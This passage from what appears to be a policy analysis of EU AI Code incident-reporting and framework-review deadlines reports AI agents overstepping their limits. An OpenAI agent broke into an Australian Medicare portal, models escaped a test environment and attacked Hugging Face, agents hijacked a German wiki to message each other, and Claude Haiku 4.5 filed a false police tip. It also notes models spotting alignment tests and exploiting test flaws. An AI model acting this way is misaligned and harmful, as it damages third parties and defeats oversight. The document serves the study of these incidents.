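In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic interfered with government websites in Australia and the United States. The Code's deadlines cover reports to the AI Office and European authorities, so they did not require either company to tell the affected agencies. But the two cases show how long it can take a developer to learn of an incident.

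Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages released to parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

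OpenAI told the agency about the breach 83 days after it happened. It apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, and then took another 29 to report it. If the Code's five-day limit had applied from August 12, the report would have been due on August 17, which is 24 days sooner but still almost two months after the breach.

OpenAI's reason for the second part of the delay was that it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The Code's staged reports address this problem by requiring a developer to send what it knows and add the rest later.

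The message also took a long time to reach senior officials after it arrived. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email after almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Developers that report to the AI Office at least have a form and a designated recipient.

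In the American case, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip among the site's spam, where it had never reached an investigator.

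In this case, most of the delay came before the company knew. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*), and notification followed at most about 19 days later. A 15-day limit would have made little difference, and a false tip that lands in spam would probably not count as serious harm anyway.

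Under Measure 9.1, developers must look for incidents, for example in police reports, news articles and research papers, but they have no deadline for finding them. Public sources would not have helped in Philadelphia, where even the victim did not know what had happened. Only Anthropic's own records showed it. A developer that checks such records daily could have to report within a week of an incident, while one that checks them every three months could report three months later and still meet the present deadlines.

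### Incidents that the rules may not cover

OpenAI found the Australian Medicare breach partly because of another incident. In July 2026, its models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI then reviewed its earlier runs and found the Medicare breach. Without the attack on Hugging Face, it might have found the breach later or not at all.

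OpenAI also told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the duties in Article 55 begin with release, and OpenAI mainly blamed a research model it had never released. The Code is broader, covering incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. But if a company disputed this, the AI Office would have to rely on the Act.

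A second difficulty is deciding how serious an incident must be. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over an abandoned German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to send each other messages, producing about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. The Commission had OpenAI's report by September 7, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not tell journalists when the report arrived. Without that date and the date OpenAI first knew of the incident, outsiders cannot work out whether the report was late.

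OpenAI filed no formal report in another case, known as the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026) and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Model Report updates are more important in borderline cases. If an agent takes over a wiki without causing damage, the event may not meet the threshold for an incident report, but it can still be a near miss or a sign that the model behaves differently than its developer assumed. Either could be grounds for an update, which would give the AI Office the information, though without a fixed deadline.

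### Updates and guidance so far

No developer appears to have published an updated Model Report under the Code. Updates may still exist, because developers normally send these documents to the AI Office confidentially. A model released in August 2025 would have reached its first six-month deadline in February 2026, half a year before the Office could enforce the rules. Some developers may have sent an update then, while others may have had no duty to because they were about to release a better model.

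The European Commission says only that the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and discussed their risk assessments with them. The Commission prefers these "technical compliance dialogues" and intends to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

The Commission has since begun to use one of those powers, the power to request information. More than 30 companies received the August 2026 requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that requests from the AI Office dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents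 in which their models gained access to other organisations' systems, and had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The answers could show whether the companies' monitoring works, but the Commission has not published them.

Developers still have little guidance on when an update is due. The AI Office does not seem to have explained what "materially undermined" or "a reasonable amount of time" means. METR (2025) offers a free template for a Framework with a section on Model Report updates, but it does not bind the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by the summer of 2027. If the review led to a fixed deadline for updates, each company could decide whether to sign the new text.

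## The yearly reassessment of a developer's safety framework

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a developer to review its Framework at least every 12 months, in a Framework assessment. The Framework describes the risk tiers, tests and safeguards the developer uses for all its models. This method can be poor even if every Model Report is up to date.

### What brings the assessment forward

The 12 months run from release. The developer must reassess the Framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the developer's adherence to it. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds.

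One trigger for reassessment is a material change in how the company develops its models, if it can reasonably foresee that the change will make at least one model's risks unacceptable. Suppose engineers have always checked a developer's training data for dangerous biology, and the developer now plans to have an AI agent do this instead. If the developer's safeguards depend on the human check, it has to reassess the Framework even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

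Serious incidents and near misses, including those involving another company's model, are also grounds for reassessment if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. If a competitor's agent breaks out of its test environment, a developer that tests similar agents in the same kind of environment has reason to check its own rules.

The remaining example is a material change in the risks of at least one model, for example because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities. This overlaps with the grounds for updating a Model Report. If a researcher finds a way around the March model's biology filter, the developer must update that model's report. It would be safer to review the Framework as well, because the Code lists a less effective safeguard as a ground for review. The developer could argue that a review is needed only if the discovery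 casts doubt on the Framework's general method, such as rules for testing filters that never covered this kind of attack.

On this literal reading, a company that releases a much more capable model every few months would have to reassess its Framework several times a year. The 12-month limit would then matter mainly to companies whose models change little. The Code sets no number of days for finishing an event-triggered assessment.

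### Adequacy and adherence

The assessment has two parts. In the adequacy part, the developer examines whether its processes and measures suit the risks of its models. It must consider how it develops, offers and uses the models now, and how it expects to over the next 12 months. For example, if it plans to sell agents that work unattended for a week, tests designed for chatbots that answer one question at a time may soon be inadequate.

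The developer can also check its old forecasts of when a model will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. If it expected this in 2029 and it happens in October 2027, the forecast is out of date, and the developer may have too little time to prepare safeguards for the next tier.

To assess its adherence, the developer lists every time it has failed to follow the Framework since the last assessment and gives the reasons. It also identifies what it must do to keep following the Framework. If it finds a risk of further lapses, it must make a plan to prevent them.

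In 2024, Anthropic did a similar check of its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month limit and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In response to the missed limit, it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests.

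The change may well have been sensible, but it shows that a company can remedy a lapse by relaxing the rule it broke. Although a regulator would want to know about both the lapse and the new rule, the Code guarantees only that it will receive the new rule.

### What the AI Office receives

After an assessment, the developer must make any necessary update to the Framework "without undue delay". It must also update the Framework at other times if the information in it is out of date or its methods are no longer state of the art. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the Framework has changed.

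Under Measure 1.4, the developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated Framework within five business days of confirming the update. For example, the developer that released its first model on March 1, 2027 might finish its assessment on March 1, 2028. If management approves the revised Framework on March 31, the AI Office must have access to it by April 7.

Measure 1.4 requires developers to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but not the assessment itself or the list of lapses. If a developer finds nothing to change, it has nothing to send under this measure, and the AI Office may not know whether the assessment took place. The AI Office can demand these documents, but it first has to decide to ask for them.

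### Which release starts the 12 months

The Code counts the 12 months from the developer's "placing of the model on the market". This phrase refers to a single model, but a Framework covers all of a developer's models. If a developer releases its first three models on March 1, June 1 and October 1, 2027, the rule can be read in at least three ways.

| Reading | First assessment due | Effect |
|---|---|---|
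| The first release starts one cycle for the whole company | March 1, 2028 | One assessment every March |
| Each release starts its own cycle | March 1, 2028 | Further assessments in June and October |
| The latest release restarts the cycle | October 1, 2028, unless another model comes out first | A company that releases a model every few months never reaches the deadline |

The last reading would defeat the purpose of a yearly review, and signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aims. Separate cycles for each model would mostly repeat work, because an assessment in March 2028 would already cover the models from June and October. A single cycle starting at the first release is the most sensible reading. A company can avoid the ambiguity by promising more than the Code clearly requires. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, provides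 for an assessment "at least annually".

METR also quotes Commission guidelines that reduce the number of releases to consider. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and anything the same company later develops from that run is part of the same model. A June product that is an improved version of the March one does not count as a new model, even if it has a new name. Outsiders often cannot tell which products share a pre-training run.

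It is also unclear whether an early assessment restarts the 12-month period. If an incident leads the developer to reassess its whole Framework in November 2027, doing so again in March 2028 would add little. But if the November assessment covered only the rules involved in the incident, skipping the March assessment could leave the rest of the Framework without a review until November 2028, 20 months after release.

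A company whose first model under the new rules came out in August 2025 would have had an assessment due in August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly which reading it applies.

### The closest equivalent in insurance

The yearly Framework assessment is closer to the policy review required by Article 41(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the original Solvency II directive, than to the Regular ORSA, although both are annual. The article requires insurers to have written policies on at least risk management, internal control, internal audit and, where relevant, outsourcing. Insurers must review these policies at least annually and adapt them to any significant change in the system or area concerned. The board must approve the policies in advance.

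In both reviews, the company examines its rules rather than one set of results. The home insurer's policy might require staff to test whether the company could survive a severe flood. When the insurer reviews the policy, it considers whether the rule defines "severe" properly. In the ORSA, it applies the rule and calculates how much capital would remain after such a flood. Similarly, a developer uses its Framework assessment to consider whether its hacking tests are hard enough, and reports a particular model's score in the Model Report.

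The adequacy part is also like the ORSA in that the developer has to look ahead, though only 12 months, whereas an insurer's projections often cover three to five years. A longer forecast would be of limited use to a developer that cannot predict what its models will be able to do in three years.

The adherence part is more like an internal audit. The same directive requires an insurer's internal auditors to evaluate whether its controls are adequate and effective, and to be independent of the staff whose work they check. The auditors report their findings to the board, which must decide what to do about each one.

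Measure 1.3 does not specify who checks a developer's adherence, so it does not by itself prevent the team that ran the safety tests from judging whether it ran them properly. The Code separately requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight and assurance, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

### Yearly reviews in California and New York

California has required a similar review since January 1, 2026. The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, apply to advanced-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least annually.

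After a "material modification" of the framework, a developer has 30 days under California law to publish the new version and a justification for the change, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The law does not define the term. A developer could use one document for both California and the EU, but the deadlines for updates would differ. If it approved a material change on March 31, 2028, it would have to give the EU's AI Office access to the new text by April 7 and publish it by April 30. The public version may omit sensitive details.

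SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

The Code has no equivalent fixed reporting schedule for unreleased models. If a company uses a powerful model internally for eight months before selling it, California could receive two summaries before the AI Office receives a Model Report.

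New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to review and update their published frameworks annually, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act uses the same revenue limit as California. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

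Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. For a company with revenue of just over $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue. By comparison, the AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least 3% of worldwide turnover.

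### Anthropic's scheduled risk reports

Anthropic has promised to report on risk more often than any of these laws require a developer to reassess its framework. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all Anthropic models that were publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have made a comparable promise.

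Outside its regular schedule, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automating AI research.

The policy also provides for an outside organisation to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. This check resembles the adherence part of a Framework assessment, with the advantage that Anthropic does not check itself. It does not cover whether the outcomes were good.

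These promises are voluntary. Anthropic (2026) uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". That document covers the four risks that the Code requires every developer to consider, so it is probably also the basis of Anthropic's Framework for the AI Office. If Anthropic broke the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not necessarily break the Code.

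Anthropic published its first report under the new policy in February 2026 and its second on August 14. If the first appeared when the policy took effect on February 24, the second came ten days before the six-month limit. On May 8, METR (2026) published an external review of the first report's section on automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

The August report corrected a serious omission in the February one, which had not considered the platforms of contractors who rated and tested Anthropic's models as a source of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters for these contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting about 50,000 people. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low",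 although it found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed.

A regular report let Anthropic correct its earlier judgement in public, but only about four months after the filters were working again. If an AI Office report had relied on those filters, Anthropic would have had grounds to update it in April.

The schedule also leaves out recent models. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the August report describes the situation on July 15, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish its next report, the information in the August one will be seven months old by then. By comparison, the figures in an ORSA report can be almost 18 months old just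 before the insurer replaces it.

### What prompted the revisions of 2025 and 2026

Frameworks under the Code are normally confidential, so developers' public safety policies are the best evidence of when and why they revise their methods. The table lists published revisions and new documents from three companies. The date for Google DeepMind comes from the Future of Life Institute, and the other dates come from the companies. The reasons are partly inferred from the timing.

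| Date | Document | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | Clearer and additional capability thresholds |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | More capable models; o3 came out the next day |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Probably Claude Opus 4, released eight days later |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Unclear |
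| December 19, 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53, which took effect 13 days later |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | View that one company cannot keep industry-wide risk low alone |
| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | Readers' comments on unclear wording |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | More powers for the trust that helps oversee the company |
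| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | A threshold for biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic wanted to redefine |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and the Code |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Difficulty defining automated AI research; more time to prepare Risk Reports |

No company gave a yearly deadline as its reason for any of these changes. Yearly deadlines may still have influenced the timing, since a company can combine a planned review with changes it wants to make anyway. The only legal deadline that clearly affected the timing was the start of SB 53. Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before that date, as *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains. If California's yearly review period runs from publication, the first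 review of that framework is due by December 19, 2026.

New models seem to have mattered more. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites the models' growing capabilities as a reason for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stricter security standard had to protect against, days before Anthropic released the first models under that standard. Anthropic said that insiders added little to the particular risks the standard addressed. The change may have been justified, but a regulator should look closely when a developer relaxes a rule just before having to apply it.

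Version 3.3 raises a similar concern. The Next Web reports that the old threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said it made the change to describe the danger more accurately. In August, the company said that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the Code, a developer would report such a change and the reasons for it to the AI Office in a changelog, but would not need the Office's approval.

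Developers cite incidents less often as a reason for revising their frameworks, but one incident prompted what may become OpenAI's largest revision. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's growing concern to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

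The rewrite was apparently not ready in time for Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, and it linked to the April 2025 policy. OpenAI thus assessed its first Critical model under a policy that was more than 16 months old and that it had already decided to replace. Still, it required stronger safeguards for Astra.

OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document it wrote for the Code, as an explanation of how its practices fit the new laws. If the Preparedness Framework changes, the Frontier Governance Framework will probably need an update too, as will the safety documentation that OpenAI wants developers to complete before they continue certain training runs. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*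 said that the company was still working on a framework for that documentation.

Revising a policy, even often, does not replace checking whether the company follows it. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 while the filters for its contractors were still off. A yearly adherence check might not have found the problem any sooner, because a check counted from the release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, would have been due on May 22, 2026, about a month after the filters were back on.

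## How fast AI capabilities change between reports

Whether six or 12 months is too long to wait for a report depends on how much AI models improve in the meantime. Researchers estimate this from the length of the tasks models can complete, how well models predict text, and their scores on difficult tests in fields such as mathematics and hacking. Models have improved rapidly on all of these measures, and several of the tests are now too easy for the best ones.

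### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they need. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, although it may finish them much faster.

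In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page updated in October, gives METR's newer figure of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that pace, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year.

Estimates for single models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 2.5 months later, at about 12. On the long-run trend, the figure would have risen to only about 6.5 hours in that time. The difference may be a real jump or noise, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

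METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR has few tasks long enough for the newest models, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Agents also sometimes exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the work. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

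The doubling time is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator needs only the doubling time to estimate growth between two reports. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

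Doublings also do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Signs that progress is speeding up

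A company first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The model's "pretraining loss" measures how badly it does this, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on the same set of its own code, which the models had not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, the loss falls about as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old one.

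The new pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, the gains from two years of research may have arrived at once. In that case the steep line shows a single catch-up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little unseen data.

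Loss also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems or write useful code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A regulator that tracked only loss would have missed that improvement.

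In 2026 the measures disagreed in the other direction. The Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that loss broke its trend while two broader capability indices did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use multiple pieces of output. The sevenfold acceleration therefore does not mean that models' abilities are growing seven times as fast.

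METR found a smaller acceleration when it examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

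METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI's help with AI research. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have had the same one-off speed-up that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index where models get only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools.

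### Mathematics and hacking

FrontierMath is a difficult mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had revised the tier in between, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision could not explain most of such a large rise. The tier can now measure little further progress, because a perfect score would be only 2.4 points higher.

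The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses METR's method to measure hacking ability, but with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded even the faster trend.

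These figures have some of the same weaknesses as METR's. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, because otherwise the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon for them. But leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

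AISI also has models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on this range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra about two months later, in early September.

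### New models every two or three months

The table lists major models from two developers. Some dates are approximate because they come from test results instead of release announcements.

| Developer | Model | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | By April |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | June |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | After July 15 |
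| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Spring |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | July, after a preview in June |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Early September |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 1 |

The date for Mythos 5 comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both companies typically released a major model every two or three months, so a six-month interval can easily include two or three releases.

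Some of these may legally count as the same model because they share a pre-training run, and new runs are probably less frequent than new products. From public information, gw infers that five to six months passed between two of OpenAI's base models in 2026.

Abilities can also change between releases, so counting only new product names can miss improvements. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model. This version was the first model to solve a range called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

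### Why a benchmark gain is not an equal gain in risk

If a capability measure doubles, the risk may grow by a larger or smaller factor, because risk depends on more than a model's abilities.

A small gain on a test can have a large effect. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts. If it improves to 90% per step, it completes the attack in about 35% of attempts, more than three times as often. But if an attack takes an expert 200 hours, a model whose time horizon rises from two hours to four is still far from being able to carry it out.

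Test tasks are often easier than real work. METR's *Notes* summarises a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed an automated test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those measured on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections did. If that continues, METR's doubling time overstates how quickly models are becoming useful in practice, to attackers as well as to companies.

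AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, so the results show what an attacker could do after getting past them, not what an ordinary user can do. Good results on safety tests may also overstate how well a model behaves in use. According to METR's summaries, recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the test environment looks fake.

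Risk can increase even if the best models do not improve. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 performed about equally well on three new ranges. Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights for download in November 2026, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Anyone can now run a model of that ability and remove its safeguards, so far more people could misuse it in November than in June.

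The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk for all organisations. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC thinks a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. An analysis from December 2025 would thus have lasted less than a year. The advice is for organisations that defend networks, but developers assess many of the same threats.

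### How much a measure grows between reports

Suppose a developer reports every *T* months and each report takes *a* months to produce. The AI Office relies on each report until the next one arrives, by which time its information is *T* + *a* months old. For an insurer with a yearly ORSA that takes six months to prepare, the information would be 18 months old.

If a capability measure doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>(T + a)/d</sup> over T + a months. The table shows this factor for several doubling times, assuming that reports take no time to produce (a = 0).

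| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over 12 months | Over six months | Over three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 4 months | 8.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| METR, software tasks | 4.24 months | 7.1 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
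| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

At METR's doubling time, if a model could complete two-hour tasks at the time of one yearly report, its successor could complete 14-hour tasks just before the next. With reports every six months, the successor could complete tasks of a little over five hours. Across METR's confidence interval, task length would grow by a factor of 5.0 to 11.4 between yearly reports and 2.2 to 3.4 between six-monthly ones.

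Preparation time has the same effect as a longer interval. With METR's figure, each month of preparation multiplies the growth by about 1.18. If a six-monthly report takes a month to produce, the growth rises from 2.7 to 3.1 times. The information in a quarterly report that takes three months to produce is six months old by the time the next report appears, as it would be with a six-monthly report produced instantly. A developer that switches to quarterly reports must therefore also test its models quickly. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation, mostly because runs fail and people have to check suspicious successes.

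These figures describe the moment just before a new report arrives. Averaged over the interval between reports, the information is only a + T/2 months old. With a report every six months and one month of preparation, the average age is four months, during which METR's measure grows by a factor of 1.9.

A suitable reporting interval also depends on whether progress speeds up. If METR's doubling time halved to 2.12 months, the measure would grow 7.1-fold in six months, as much as it now does in a year. Such calculations can quickly go out of date. AISI's November 2025 estimate implied that hacking ability would grow 2.8-fold in a year, but its estimate three months later implied 5.9-fold growth.

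### How long a sudden jump can go unreported

The growth formula assumes steady progress, but in about two months OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt at the Zero Energy range to completing it. How soon the AI Office hears about progress matters more when it comes in a jump like this.

Suppose a trigger, such as the Code's duty to update a Model Report when its reasoning no longer holds, catches a share p of all capability jumps. The AI Office receives a report on each of these L months after the jump. The next scheduled report catches the others. If jumps are equally likely at any time, those that the trigger misses wait half an interval on average, so the mean delay for all jumps is

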